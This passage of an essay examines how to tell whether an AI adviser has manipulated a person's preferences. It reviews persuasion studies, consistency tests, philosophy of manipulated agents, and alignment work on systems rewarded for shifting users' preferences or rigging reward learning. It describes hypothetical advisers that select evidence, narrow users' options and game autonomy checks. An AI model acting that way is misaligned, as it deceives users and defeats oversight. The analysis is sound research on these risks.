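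These participants may have changed their minds because they learned new facts, which is a reasonable way to form an opinion. An experiment that records only levels of agreement can't distinguish that from being outtalked. A follow-up, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), gives some reason to think that the pace of the conversation matters. It matched AI systems against 56 elite debaters, including four world champions, who had helped choose the topics and had done about eight hours of paid research. The debaters moved opinion by 8.3 points, and the AI systems moved it by 4.6 points more. After another eight hours of coaching with the AI that had beaten them, the debaters still trailed by 4.1 points.

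Debaters had written about 54 words at a time and taken about a minute and a half, whereas the AI had written 294 words almost instantly. When the researchers made the AI write at human length and speed, the gap closed, and it did exactly as well as the coached debaters. So its advantage seems to have come from supplying more material faster, not from better arguments. It was still as persuasive as a champion debater, and so more persuasive than most people we usually talk to. The advantage was also somewhat smaller with people who already knew more about the issue.

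A test of autonomy that rewards a detailed record of reasoning, for example by counting reasons, will tend to give the highest mark to the person who has had the most help. Someone who has spent an hour with a persuasive system will have a longer list of reasons than someone who has thought about the matter alone on a walk.

### Records with two writers

If someone uses a writing assistant, the record of their reasoning may not even be in their own words. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023), Maurice Jakesch and colleagues had 1,506 people write a short post on whether social media is good for society. Some had an assistant that suggested how to continue and was set to favour one side. Those people argued for the assistant's side more often, and in a survey afterwards their own opinions leaned the same way. Many had not noticed that the assistant was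 biased. Language models have improved a great deal since then, but whatever their quality, a person can accept a phrase to save typing and end up making an argument they had not intended to make.

The Habermas Machine is an AI system that writes a shared conclusion for a whole group. Michael Henry Tessler, Michiel Bakker and colleagues described it in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (2024). Each member of a small group privately writes an opinion on a question. One language model drafts several group statements, a second predicts how each member would rank them, and a voting rule picks a winner from the predicted rankings. The members then criticise the winning statement and the system revises it. Participants preferred its statements to those of human mediators somewhat more often than not, and groups tended to end up less divided.

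The system picks those statements because it predicts that members will approve of them. Their approval therefore mostly confirms that the prediction was good, and is weak evidence that a statement captures how they reasoned, even if it reads like the outcome of a deliberation with reasons on each side. The design has one protection that the pharmacist lacks. Members write down their opinions before the machine shows them anything, so an observer can compare the final statement with those opinions and see whose reasons were left out.

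### Features that are harder to supply from outside

An influencer can easily supply some features of a trace, including any number of reasons, counterarguments and answers to those counterarguments. If a test checks whether the pharmacist has considered the case against teaching, an adviser rewarded for her passing will choose three objections she can answer, and may leave out the one that might have changed her mind.

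Her brother might instead check the logs for who first raised each point, since a reason that she brought up herself looks more like her own. But this test would push the adviser to ask leading questions until she supplied the reasons herself, which could well influence her more than if the adviser had stated them. Strandberg and colleagues review research, going back to a 1954 experiment by Janis and King, in which people who argue for a position out loud move towards it more than people who do not.

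Sources she sought out unprompted are better evidence. An adviser has less control over what she hears from a former teacher she tracked down herself than over what it tells her. This advantage shrinks once unprompted search earns a reward, because the adviser can make her curious about sources that suit it. As the retired teacher's case shows, it can also prepare for a source it expects her to consult. The most informative searches are those the adviser did not foresee and those that could have undermined the plan.

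Another approach is to test the stated reasons on a question that nobody has rehearsed. If the pharmacist wants to teach because she likes dealing with people, a job in a patient clinic should appeal to her. Her brother could ask her about that job, or about a teaching post that is mostly paperwork. The method of Morris and colleagues does this systematically. She would choose one job from each of a hundred invented pairs, and an observer would compare how much each factor weighed in her choices with the weight she gave it in her explanation. A recited explanation should match poorly, at least until advisers start coaching people on invented jobs. But this detects only the first kind of failure. A preference built on selected evidence would pass, because she really would be choosing for the reasons she gave.

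Another possible test, based on choice blindness, is to misquote a person's stated views to her and see whether she objects. Hall and colleagues considered using this to test whether an attitude is real, but were reluctant because it would imply that about half the Swedish public had no real opinion on the leading moral controversies of the day. Whether people correct an error also depends on their confidence and on how much they trust whoever made it. Someone whom an adviser had drilled for months would correct a misquotation at once, even if she had not reached the preference herself.

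To detect selected evidence, an observer needs to know what the person could have seen but didn't, and no record of her reasoning contains that. It is easier to prevent the influencer from selecting the evidence. If someone with no stake in her decision drew the school for her trial day at random from all the schools in the county, the company could no longer tailor the day to win customers. She might still get an easy class by luck, but no more often than anyone else would. The adviser could still influence how she interpreted the visit when they discussed it that evening.

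## Do consistent and stable preferences show autonomy?

The pharmacist's brother could also set aside her reasons and ask whether her choices are consistent. Consistency checks appeal to institutions because the examiner doesn't need a view about what people should want. A regulator could give the users of every AI adviser the same hundred choices and count the contradictions.

### What the checks can detect

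The simplest check is for transitivity. Someone who prefers teaching to clinic work, and clinic work to dispensing, should prefer teaching to dispensing. If she prefers dispensing to teaching, her preferences form a cycle, and no single ranking can fit all three. A trader could exploit her by charging a small fee for each swap around the cycle.

The generalized axiom of revealed preference (GARP) applies the same idea to spending. A person who buys one bundle of goods when she could have afforded another reveals that she likes the first at least as much. If she has revealed, directly or through a chain of choices, that she likes bundle A at least as much as bundle B, she violates GARP by buying B when A costs less. Suppose the pharmacist has £100 to spend on training in spring and £100 in autumn.

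| Season | Price of a teaching session | Price of a pharmacy session | What she buys | Cost of the other season's bundle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spring | £10 | £20 | 2 teaching, 4 pharmacy | £80 |
| Autumn | £20 | £10 | 4 teaching, 2 pharmacy | £80 |

In both spring and autumn, she could have bought the other season's bundle and had £20 left. Her choices therefore violate the generalized axiom of revealed preference (GARP), because no fixed ranking that favors more training over less would lead her to make both purchases.

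*Revealed Rationality* (Andrews, 2026) explains why economists rely on this axiom. The economist Sydney Afriat proved that a person's purchases satisfy GARP if and only if the person could have been maximizing a single utility function, which is a numerical ranking of bundles. If the purchases satisfy GARP, no other test of the same data can show that they were irrational in this sense.

Afriat's efficiency index measures how serious a violation is. It counts a bundle as rejected only if it cost no more than a fraction $e$ of what the person spent, and the score is the largest $e$ at which the contradictions disappear. The pharmacist's rejected bundles each cost 80% of her budget, so her score is 0.8. *How General Are Measures of Choice Consistency?* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) explains that a score of 0.95 means some utility function ranks every chosen bundle above anything more than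 5% cheaper.

A pass means little if the choices gave the person no chance to fail. If prices had stayed the same and only the pharmacist's budget had changed, she would have passed however she spent it, because the smaller budget could never have bought what she chose with the larger one. An influencer who decides which choices people face can therefore make the test easy to pass.

Two other checks repeat a question. Asking it in different words, or with the options in a different order, can reveal that the answer depends on how the question is presented. Asking it again after some months can reveal that the first answer came from a passing mood. The pharmacist wanted to teach in March and still wanted to in June, so the wish was probably not just a reaction to one bad week.

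### Consistent answers from an arbitrary start

Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec (2003), in *Coherent Arbitrariness*, found that people can be consistent about values they picked up by accident. They showed 55 business students six products, such as wine and computer accessories. The students first said whether they would buy each product for a dollar amount equal to the last two digits of their social security number, then stated the most they would pay. The students knew they might have to buy something at these prices. Students whose digits were in the top fifth offered $56 on average for a cordless keyboard, compared with $16 in the bottom fifth. Yet more than 95% of the students valued the keyboard above a cordless trackball, and the better wine above the ordinary one.

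In the second experiment, 132 people listened to an unpleasant high-pitched sound for 30 seconds. The researchers asked some of them whether they would hypothetically hear it again for 10 cents, asked others about 50 cents, and gave the rest no figure. Everyone then named the lowest payment they would accept for 10, 30 and 60 seconds of the sound, three times each. People given the 50-cent figure asked for about 60 cents on average, and those given the 10-cent figure asked for about 40. Within each group, people sensibly asked for more when the sound lasted longer. Across all groups, the averages for the three durations were 28, 49 and 66 cents. The gap between the groups did not close over the nine rounds.

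The software in this experiment also enforced consistency. After each answer, it asked whether the person would accept five cents less or five cents more, and if the replies didn't fit the stated price, it asked the person to reconsider. This could make a person's answers agree with each other, but it did not remove the effect of the anchor.

Ariely and colleagues suggest that people begin with a range of acceptable prices, settle on one at their first decision, and then keep later decisions in line with it. In another experiment, 44 students heard three different sounds, with anchor prices of 10, 50 and 90 cents presented in rising or falling order. By the third sound, those who had started at 90 cents asked for 63 cents on average, while those who had started at 10 cents asked for 45, even though the first group's latest anchor was 10 cents and the second group's was 90. A second framing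 may therefore fail to expose an arbitrary preference if the first has already fixed the person's answer.

Agreement with other people was no better as a check. When people in small groups bid against each other for payment to hear the sounds, bids within a group moved closer together, but groups given different starting numbers did not converge. A researcher who studied only one person or group would have seen orderly preferences. The researchers could see that the preferences were arbitrary only because they had given different people different starting numbers.

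In another experiment that used social security numbers, the anchors changed how much payment people wanted for hearing the sound, but not how annoying they ranked it against events such as missing a bus. Similarly, a figure the adviser mentioned early on might affect how large a pay cut the pharmacist will accept to teach, without affecting which jobs she finds pleasant.

### How well the finding has held up

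Maniadis, Tufano and List (2014), in *One Swallow Doesn't Make a Summer*, repeated the second experiment with 116 students in Bologna. Students who had considered 50 cents asked for 25.2 cents on average, and those who had considered 10 cents asked for 19.6. The difference was 29%, compared with 50% in the original, and was not statistically significant ($p = 0.253$). When the researchers left answers above 100 cents as they were, instead of counting them as 101, the two averages were almost identical.

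This doesn't show that the original effect was absent. Simonsohn, Simmons and Nelson (2013), in *Forthcoming in the American Economic Review*, note that the replication was too imprecise to distinguish no effect from a sizable one. Nearly half of its participants' valuations were 10 cents or less, which left little room for a low anchor to reduce them. Maniadis and colleagues also warn against concluding much from one small experiment. They could not make a full comparison because the second experiment's original data are lost, and one of its reported statistical tests can't be right as printed.

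Other studies of random anchors have had mixed results. *On the Robustness of Anchoring Effects in WTP and WTA Experiments* reports very weak effects on how people value ordinary goods and none on how they value lotteries, whereas Simonsohn and colleagues describe successful replications of the social security experiment. *Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects*, a meta-analysis of 2,601 effects on many kinds of judgement, finds a large overall effect (0.825 standard deviations), even after allowing for publication bias. But it finds smaller or no effects when the anchors are random numbers or when people have financial incentives. In *Anchoring in Economics*, Maniadis pools 53 studies of prices and finds a moderate effect, smaller than early studies reported. Incentives make no clear difference in that analysis, but non-random anchors have more influence than random ones.

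The 2003 figures therefore probably overstate how far a random number moves most people. That is only slightly reassuring about an AI adviser, since the numbers it mentions will usually seem relevant. If it says that most people who leave pharmacy accept a pay cut of £8,000, the pharmacist has some reason to take the figure seriously, and she may base later decisions on it even if it is wrong. In *Uninformative Anchors Have Persistent Effects on Valuation Judgments*, Yoon and Fong (2019) found that the effect of random anchors on what people would pay faded over long periods but did not disappear. Some of the apparent stability in people's preferences may therefore come from an arbitrary starting number.

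### Implanted preferences can pass every test

Treating consistency as a sign of autonomy also has a logical problem, which would remain even if anchoring never worked on anyone. Neth discusses it while asking how to avoid proxy failure. One proposal is to require only that an agent's preferences obey the axioms of decision theory, instead of specifying what it should value. The agent would then maximize some utility function. Neth replies that the axioms don't restrict which one, so an AI system could satisfy all of them and still kill everyone. Requiring the system to learn people's preferences as well wouldn't avoid the problem, because learning someone's preferences is no easier than constructing a good proxy for them.

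The same reasoning applies to a person under someone else's influence. Suppose a company that sells courses could make the pharmacist care only about how many training sessions she attends, of whatever kind. On each budget she would buy as many as she could afford. Her purchases would satisfy GARP at any prices, and her efficiency score would be 1. Afriat's theorem guarantees that some utility function fits her choices, but not that she had any part in forming it.

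Passing a consistency test can even be evidence against authenticity. In the earlier example of 1,000 preferences, 700 are authentic and 80% of those pass. If somebody has implanted the other 300 carefully enough that they all pass, 860 preferences pass and only 65% of those are authentic, compared with 70% of all 1,000.

Coherence-based theories of autonomy require more than consistent and stable preferences, since a person's character includes convictions that no list of purchases reveals. Someone trying to shape a person's preferences would have to change more of the person to meet this standard, but a strict coherentist would then accept the result as autonomous.

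Research on ordinary shoppers gives another reason not to treat a high consistency score as a sign of autonomy. Crawford and Pless (2026), in *Does Anxiety Improve Economic Decision-Making?*, analysed a year of purchases by 1,664 Danish households and estimated that inconsistency cost them almost half of their day-to-day budgets on average. A strict pass mark would therefore fail many people whose right to choose their own groceries nobody doubts. People who reported stress or worry were more consistent than others in similar circumstances, possibly because worry made them pay closer attention to prices. The data are observational, so they don't prove that worry makes people more consistent. If it does, someone could raise people's scores by making them anxious.

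Consistency in one kind of choice is also a poor predictor of consistency in another. Chen and colleagues compared two years of supermarket purchases by 1,055 people in southern China with the same people's choices in an investment experiment. Consistency in the supermarket was uncorrelated with consistency in the experiment. Consistency was moderately correlated across different experimental tasks, but only weakly to moderately across food categories and periods in the supermarket. If the pharmacist chose consistently between invented investments, her brother would learn little about how she chooses between careers.

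### Does rewarding consistency narrow what people want?

A consistency test can miss an implanted preference, and rewarding an influencer for consistency may also give it a reason to reduce the range of things a person wants. If the pharmacist is considering ten careers, her preferences could form a cycle in any of 120 sets of three. With four careers there are 4 such sets, and with two there are none. Suppose one set in fifty produces a cycle, and the examiner asks only about careers she is considering. If an adviser persuades her to drop six of the ten, the expected number of cycles falls from 2.4 to 0.08, even though she has not thought any harder about the remaining four.

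Rigid rules have the same effect. Someone who always takes the job with the most patient contact will never have cyclic preferences, however many jobs she considers. Rewarding stability over time would also give the adviser a reason to discourage new experiences, since a day in a school might change her mind.

Broad preferences can be consistent too, so narrowing them is only one way to raise the score. An honest adviser could point out a contradiction and help the pharmacist think it through. She might find that she had been picturing two different kinds of clinic, or that she had forgotten about weekend shifts. But the adviser would have to work through the conflicts one at a time, and new options could create more. Dropping options removes many conflicts at once, so narrowing seems easier, at least where the test doesn't measure how many things a person still cares about.

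Some evidence suggests that consistency and uniformity can occur together. *The Emergence of Economic Rationality of GPT* (2023) compared an early chatbot model's choices with those of human subjects. The model's choices were more consistent, and its preferences varied less. According to Andrews, its efficiency scores averaged more than 0.997, but the tests involved only two goods and few budgets, so richer tests might have revealed more violations. If many people took their preferences from such a system, their choices might become both more consistent and more alike. The comparison doesn't show that this happens, or that the model was consistent because its preferences were uniform.

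Research on financial advice comes closer to the question. In simulations described by MIT Sloan, Choukhmane and colleagues gave ChatGPT 5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash real people's requests for advice, and used the replies to guide virtual people from age 22 to 90. With this advice, the virtual people made decisions closer to standard economic models than real people do. For instance, they spread their spending more evenly over a lifetime. But the people were simulated, and following a standard savings plan is different from having fewer wants.

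Greubel, Guhling and Herweg (2026), in *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making*, had real participants choose between two virtual index funds, one of which was strictly better. A chatbot raised the share of people choosing the better fund by more than 20 percentage points when it promoted that fund, and lowered it by almost 30 when it promoted the other. AI advice can therefore make choices more or less rational, depending on the adviser's aim. Someone who always followed a chatbot promoting the worse fund would consistently choose that fund.

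None of these studies rewarded an adviser for making its users' preferences consistent and then measured what the users still cared about. The claim that such an adviser would narrow its users' interests therefore rests mainly on its incentive to do so. A recommender system rewarded for predicting clicks has a similar incentive, because a person with few interests is easier to predict, but the incentive alone doesn't show how much the system changes people. An experiment could test the claim by randomly assigning people to advisers with different rewards, then measuring how consistently they rank options and which options they would still consider.

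### When it is reasonable to fail

GARP treats all of a person's choices as if they came from one unchanging set of preferences. The pharmacist's spring and autumn purchases together violate it, but she may have decided over the summer to become a teacher. Her brother could check whether her choices within each season are consistent. If they are, a change of mind is more likely than confusion. The check would not show whether she or the adviser caused the change.

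Circumstances can also make inconsistent choices sensible. Chen and colleagues found that shoppers' consistency in the supermarket varied with the season, time of day and discounts. Andrews notes that one standard test of choice under uncertainty excludes people who expect to need money more in some situations than in others, and people who prefer known risks to unknown ones. He proposes penalizing inconsistency when training AI systems, but warns that coherent preferences can still be terrible and that the penalty should not be the only objective.

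Ambivalence is a problem for many tests because they require an answer to every question. A person who values two careers in ways she can't compare may choose one on Monday and the other on Tuesday. An adviser that made her indifferent to one career would raise her score without making her more autonomous. Letting people answer "I can't decide" would help, although an adviser rewarded for definite answers would have a reason to discourage that reply.

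People have less excuse for changing their answer after a trivial change in wording. Suppose the brother tells his sister that four in five new teachers stay beyond their first few years, and she is eager to start. A week later he tells her that one in five leaves, and she wants to remain in pharmacy. Both statements describe the same fact, so unless something else happened that week, her preference is probably not settled on this point. It may still be authentic, because people are often unsure about things they have thought about entirely alone. But he learns where a small push could have made a difference. If she stays firm, he learns less, since she and the adviser may already have discussed the figure many times.

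## Can the history of a preference settle what its present state cannot?

Some philosophers think that whether a preference is autonomous depends on how it was formed. Similarly, a forged banknote can look exactly like a real one but is a forgery because of where it came from. The pharmacist's approval, her reasons and the consistency of her choices describe her as she is now, and an adviser could have produced all of them. On this view, her brother should ask how she came to want to teach.

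### Two people with the same values

The case for looking at history rests on a thought experiment by Alfred Mele, retold in Matheson's *The Threat from Manipulation Arguments* (2018). Ann is an exceptionally hard-working philosopher. Her colleague Beth is equally talented but finds other pursuits more fulfilling, so she does only as much academic work as she must. Their dean wants more from Beth, so psychologists identify the ranking of values that drives Ann, and neuroscientists implant the same ranking in Beth and erase whatever competes with it. Beth now works as hard as Ann, and on critical reflection both women fully support their way of life.

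Most people want to say that Ann's devotion to her work is her own and Beth's is not. But a present-state criterion depends only on how a person is now, and Ann and Beth are now alike in every relevant respect, so any such criterion must give the same verdict on both. If the verdicts ought to differ, something about the past has to count. Better measurement wouldn't change this, because the argument applies even to an observer who knows everything about both women's present minds.

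One objection is that the two aren't really alike. The philosopher David Shoemaker suggests that a victim of mind control can't critically reflect on the implanted motives or change them, in which case a test of that ability would expose her. Weimer (2009), in *Beyond History*, replies that a manipulator can leave the ability intact. He can place the new values at the centre of her identity, so that she uses them to judge the rest of her life and seldom judges the values themselves. Shoemaker's test may still detect crude manipulation.

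### Is the manipulated person autonomous too?

Structuralists, who think that only a person's present psychology matters, can treat Ann and Beth alike. Cyr, in *Why Compatibilists Must Be Internalists*, quotes a 2002 reply in which Frankfurt wrote that if someone is wholeheartedly behind a desire that fits well with the rest of his mind, "it really does not matter how he got that way" for moral responsibility. In Frankfurt's view, even a person whose whole character was replaced by a manipulator is responsible for what follows, because circumstances beyond our control form all of us, and it makes no difference whether these are natural forces or other people's designs.

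Much of this debate concerns moral responsibility, which is not the same as autonomy. We might blame a man for a fraud he committed because of values he learned in a cult, and still doubt that the values are his own. But questions about responsibility and autonomy have the same structure, and people's intuitions about Beth are relevant to both.

Derk Pereboom uses manipulated agents to argue against compatibilism, the view that people can be free and responsible even if earlier causes determine everything they do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Compatibilism* gives the general form of the argument. A manipulated agent is not free or responsible, although she meets the compatibilists' conditions. An ordinary person in a deterministic world is no different in any relevant way, so that person is not free or responsible either. Compatibilists who give a soft-line reply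 look for a relevant difference, such as the manipulated agent's history. In *Resisting the manipulation argument*, McKenna (2014) takes a hard line instead and resists the intuition that a radically manipulated agent is not free and responsible.

The hard line is more stable, because whenever a soft-line reply relies on a condition that the manipulated agent fails, a critic can invent a manipulator who makes her meet it. The hard line also becomes more plausible as time passes after the manipulation. If Beth has lived by her new values for twenty years and built her friendships around them, it would be strange to tell her that they belong to somebody else. Structuralists can still condemn the dean, because the earlier Beth never agreed to the operation.

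The drawback is that Beth's devotion to her work must count as fully hers on the morning after the operation. That is hard to accept, and the usual defence may not help. McKenna and Sofia Jeppsson appeal partly to how things look to the agent, but Moore argues that hard-line replies of this kind fail. The agent's perspective is an especially poor guide when the question is whether an influencer has shaped it.

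Cyr proposes a compromise, using another of Mele's cases. A different Beth has worked for years to become kind, while a man called Chuck has worked just as hard to rid himself of mercy. Overnight, manipulators replace this Beth's values with Chuck's, and the next day she kills a neighbour. Cyr holds that her present psychology makes her responsible, but less responsible than Chuck, because he had some control over becoming a killer and she had none. If autonomy works the same way, a manipulated person could have enough of it to be protected from being overruled, but still have less than her twin. An institution that accepted this could respect the pharmacist's wish and also treat a bad history as a reason to restrain the adviser.

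### Two historical tests and how to pass them

Christman, in *Autonomy, Self-Knowledge, and Liberal Legitimacy*, proposes a test of non-alienation. A person is autonomous with respect to a trait only if she would not feel deeply alienated from it when reflecting on it in light of its history. She is alienated from the trait if she wants to reject it and feels that it constrains her like an external force. Christman imagines a revolutionary who discovers that she is devoted to her cause only because kidnappers once subjected her to torture whose memory she had suppressed. If she would disavow her devotion on learning this, her autonomy is in question. The reflection is hypothetical, and it doesn't count if drugs, intimidation or a severely restrictive education would fix its result in advance.

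Weimer doubts that this test can separate psychological twins, because a person's present mind determines how she would respond. Suppose both Ann and Beth learn that neuroscientists gave them their values. If Ann would shrug and go back to work, so would Beth, since she now has the same attitudes. Christman could answer that Beth's implanted values distort her reflection, but then only the ban on distortion separates the twins, and someone has to decide which influences count as distorting.

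Another difficulty is that the test is hypothetical. A review of Christman's 2009 book *The Politics of Persons* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews objects that people who had never asked themselves what a good life is could count as fully autonomous, as long as they would not be alienated if they did ask. This is also a practical problem for an observer, who must either predict how the pharmacist would react to the history of her wish or tell her that history and watch what she does.

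An adviser rewarded for the pharmacist's reaction to the history would have an incentive to be the one who tells it. In a later formulation that Weimer quotes, Christman requires that the history be "adequately described", which rules out lies. But the adviser could truthfully remind her that she mentioned teaching first, and leave out that it followed up on every remark she made against pharmacy and ignored the rest. It could also try to change what she thinks of being influenced. If she comes to believe that good guidance is a gift and that nobody makes big decisions alone, even a complete account of the seven months won't alienate her from the result.

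Mele's test directly concerns how a person acquired a value. As Weimer explains it, a person does not hold a value authentically if it arose by bypassing her capacities for control over her mental life and she is now practically unable to shed it. These capacities include rationally assessing and revising her values. Mele makes exceptions, for instance when the person arranged the bypassing herself. The test easily separates Ann from Beth, because the neuroscientists bypassed Beth's judgement altogether.

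An adviser that influences the pharmacist through conversation can pass Mele's test in either of two ways, because failing requires both bypassing her capacities and leaving her unable to shed the value. The adviser can work through her reasoning by asking questions, giving arguments and showing her true but carefully selected evidence, like the company with its well-behaved class. It can also leave her able to give up the wish, even if she never has any inclination to do so.

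Weimer uses cases of addiction to show that what happens after a value has formed also matters. Alice, an addiction specialist, carefully decides to make herself dependent on heroin for research. When she later judges the experiment too dangerous, she can't stop. Her craving grew out of her own reflection, so Mele's test doesn't exclude it, but it no longer seems under her control. Another addict could stop if she decided to, but the drug prevents her from ever thinking clearly about whether she should. Weimer concludes that a person must remain able to recognize evidence against a value and to act on that recognition. Martin Luther could say he was unable to do otherwise and still hold his convictions autonomously, provided he could have responded to proof that the biblical passages behind them were forged.

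The pharmacist's brother could test this by bringing her solid evidence that teaching would suit her badly and seeing whether she takes it seriously. An adviser could spoil the test by preparing her for the evidence, or get round it by leaving her open-minded but making sure such evidence seldom reaches her.

Mele (2025), in *Moral Responsibility*, defends a narrower condition. It concerns someone whose values, for which she was responsible, ruled out for years even wanting to do a certain act. She is not responsible for doing it if recent manipulation without her consent suddenly and radically transformed those values, leaving her either unable to act otherwise or able to do so only because of her new values. Mele describes a past that a responsible person must lack, instead of one she must have, because an imaginary being who came into existence a moment ago with a complete adult mind might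 be responsible for its first act. This negative form suits institutions because the pharmacist would not have to prove that she formed her wish well. Anyone who wanted to discount it would have to identify an episode that spoiled it.

But a slow influencer would never fit this description. The pharmacist had not spent years ruling out teaching, and nothing about her changed overnight. Mele doesn't claim that everyone the condition doesn't cover is responsible. In one of his examples, manipulators implant a nice child's values in a badly behaved little boy while he sleeps. The boy is too young to have long-standing values, so the condition doesn't apply, but Mele is very reluctant to credit him with his next good deed. McKenna disagrees, arguing that a child's first values are a matter of luck anyway.

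Anyone examining a preference's history should also look for influences that nobody intended. Some philosophers explain the intuition about Beth by saying that other people covertly controlled her. Matheson answers that an agent can seem just as unfree when the controlling force has no intentions. If that is right, an AI system could undermine someone's autonomy even if nobody planned it and the system merely learned to do whatever raised its score.

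### Which version of a person should a system serve?

Computer scientists face the same problem when they specify what a system should maximize. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote et al., 2024) extends the Markov decision process, the standard model of an agent that chooses actions step by step and collects rewards. In its Dynamic Reward Markov Decision Process, the reward $R_\theta(s_t,a_t,s_{t+1})$ for moving from one state of the world to the next depends on the person's cognitive state $\theta$, which includes beliefs and emotions as well as preferences. The system's actions can change $\theta$. The same action can therefore earn different rewards from the same person at different times, and the designers have to decide which of that person's evaluations counts.

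In their main example, an AI system can show conspiracy theories to a man called Bob or do nothing. Showing them makes him a conspiracy theorist, and doing nothing returns him to his natural state. Bob in his natural state rates each exposure at −100, and Bob the conspiracy theorist rates it at +100. Suppose that Bob in his natural state rates doing nothing at 0. If each step counts as Bob sees it at the time, showing him conspiracy theories for $H$ steps earns

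$$-100+100(H-1)=100(H-2)$$

so the system should convert him whenever it plans more than two steps ahead. Carroll and colleagues argue that recommender systems trained on clicks over long periods come close to this objective.

They compare eight notions of alignment. The table applies each to Bob, who starts in his natural state and meets the system five times.

| Notion of alignment | Whose evaluation counts | Score for converting Bob | Main weakness |
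|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Bob at each moment | 300 | Later enthusiasm pays for the early objection |
| Final reward | Bob at the end | 500 | Earlier objections count for nothing |
| Initial reward | Bob at the start | −500 | It can lock in bad starting preferences |
| Natural shifts reward | Bob as he would have been without the system | −500 | It gives up on improving on that course |
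| Constrained real-time reward | Bob at each moment, but the system may not alter how his preferences develop | Forbidden | Often only inaction remains |
| Myopic reward | Bob now, with no thought for later steps | −100 at the first step | It overlooks delayed harm |
| Privileged reward | Whichever Bob the designers think is right | −500 or 500 | Somebody has to choose |
| ParetoUD | Every possible Bob, none of whom may lose compared with inaction | Forbidden | Often only inaction remains |

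Final reward is the formal version of judging an influence by people's approval afterward. Kanwal and Tran's condition of reflective endorsement has this form. Carroll and colleagues also say that the usual training of chatbots on people's ratings resembles final reward, since people rate an answer after reading it.

Most of the other notions leave Bob alone, but each fails in some other case. If Bob starts out as a conspiracy theorist, initial reward favours keeping him one, even if he later changes his mind. Myopic reward favours clickbait, which pleases users now but loses their trust later. Initial reward and natural shifts reward both fail in an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit. Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he won't pursue it unless his AI assistant motivates him. Once he is a poet, he will hate the life, with a reward of −10 per step. Left alone, he would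 still want to be a poet, so both objectives favour pushing him into it. Judging a system by a person's uninfluenced preferences can thus reward it for changing those preferences.

The two notions that forbid Bob's conversion are safer but would also restrict a good teacher. Constrained real-time reward forbids any change to how preferences develop. ParetoUD, which combines Pareto efficiency with "unambiguous desirability", allows a change if every version of the person would find the system's behaviour at least as good as inaction. This permits some beneficial influence, but a therapist who helped a patient out of a harmful habit might fail the test because the version of the patient who still has the habit objects.

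Carroll and colleagues assume that the system knows every $\theta$ and how it changes, and they use toy examples. The examples prove that each notion can fail, but they don't show how often it would. Carroll and colleagues also point out that different situations can have the same mathematics. Suppose that Bob hates running, and the AI system persuades him to go for a run. He rates the first run at −100 and later ones at +100. These numbers match those for the conspiracy theories, but many people would be glad if a friend did this for them. A rule that uses only the numbers has to treat the two cases the same way.

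### Taking the preference out of the reward

The natural shifts reward follows earlier work by Carroll and others on recommender systems, which aimed to estimate and penalize the preference shifts a system induces. It requires a counterfactual baseline, which is what the person would have preferred without the influence. The path-specific objectives of Farquhar and colleagues also use a baseline, but to deny the system any reward for changes in what the person wants rather than to penalize those changes.

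Let $Z_a$ be the preferences that the pharmacist would have after the adviser takes action $a$, and let $\bar a$ be a default action, such as a neutral reply. Ordinary training maximises the reward $R(a,Z_a)$. A path-specific objective maximises $R(a,Z_{\bar a})$, the reward for $a$ if her preferences had developed as they would after the default. Suppose that she would rate a reply with accurate pay figures 6 under either set of preferences. She would rate a flattering reply 5 with the preferences she would have after the default, but the flattery makes her so enthusiastic about teaching that she rates it 9. The flattering reply therefore scores higher under ordinary training, 9 to 6, while the reply with pay figures scores higher under the path-specific objective, 6 to 5.

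An adviser trained in this way has no incentive to change what she wants, but it may still do so as a side effect. If some third reply would earn 7 after the default and also turn her against pharmacy, the adviser will choose it. The method is therefore safe only if preferences are stable under unintended influence. Farquhar and colleagues compare a stable state to a puzzle box that opens under the right pressure in the right places but stays shut under random fumbling, and they say that proving any system stable is an open challenge. Experiments also can't reveal path-specific effects that extend beyond a single step, so for seven months of conversation the designers would have to rely on a causal model of how her preferences respond. If the model is wrong, the adviser may earn reward for influence that the objective was meant to exclude.

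*Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) studies a system that has to find out its goal while pursuing it. The example is a child who asks one parent whether to become a banker or a doctor, and adopts whatever the parent says. Success as a banker is worth 10 and success as a doctor only 1, because banking is easier to succeed at. If the child knows that the mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor", it can ask the mother and collect 10. The child appears to be learning a goal but is really choosing one, and Armstrong and colleagues call such a process riggable.

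A process is unriggable if nothing the learner does can shift the expected result. This would be true if each parent were equally likely to give either answer, independently of the other, since the child would have an even chance of each career whichever parent they asked. But when the parents disagree, the choice of whom to ask still settles the career, so no fact about the family determines the right goal in advance. An unriggable process can also go badly wrong. Suppose a coin toss decides whether a chess program plays white or black, and the program is rewarded if its side wins. Before the toss, the program can arrange to be rewarded if the opposite side wins instead. White and black are still equally likely to be the rewarded side, so nothing is rigged, but the program makes the change because losing on purpose is much easier than winning.

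The stricter requirement is that learning be uninfluenceable. The goal must depend on facts about the world that the learner can discover but not alter, as when the child would get the same answer from either parent. The pharmacist's adviser would rig the answer if it asked about her job only after bad shifts. A balanced schedule of questions might remove that bias, but her wish could still depend on which conversation settled it. For its learning to be uninfluenceable, the adviser would have to discover something that was already true of her, and there may be no such fact if she formed the wish during their conversations. Armstrong and colleagues offer a counterfactual method that makes any learning process uninfluenceable. In her case, the obvious counterfactual is what she would have wanted without the adviser's involvement, which somebody would have to estimate.

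### Estimating influence with a group left alone

Nobody can observe how the pharmacist would have lived without the adviser, but a company can observe other people who don't have it. It could give the adviser to a random half of 1,000 interested pharmacists and make the rest, the holdout group, wait seven months. In Mele's thought experiment, Ann and Beth have different pasts but the same present. Here the two groups start out alike, apart from chance differences, and then have different experiences. If, after seven months, 150 of the 500 users want to leave pharmacy, compared with 100 of the 500 in the holdout group, the adviser has raised the share from 20% to 30%.

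These figures are consistent with the adviser having changed the minds of anywhere from 10% to 50% of users. It changed 10% if it only ever encouraged people to leave, and 50% if it persuaded everyone who would have left to stay and a different 30% to leave. For a user who now wants to leave, the chance that she would have wanted to stay without the adviser is between a third and 100%. The brother would learn that his suspicion is reasonable, but he still couldn't confirm it.

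Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner (2022), in *Performative Power*, propose a measure of how far a firm could move people if it tried:

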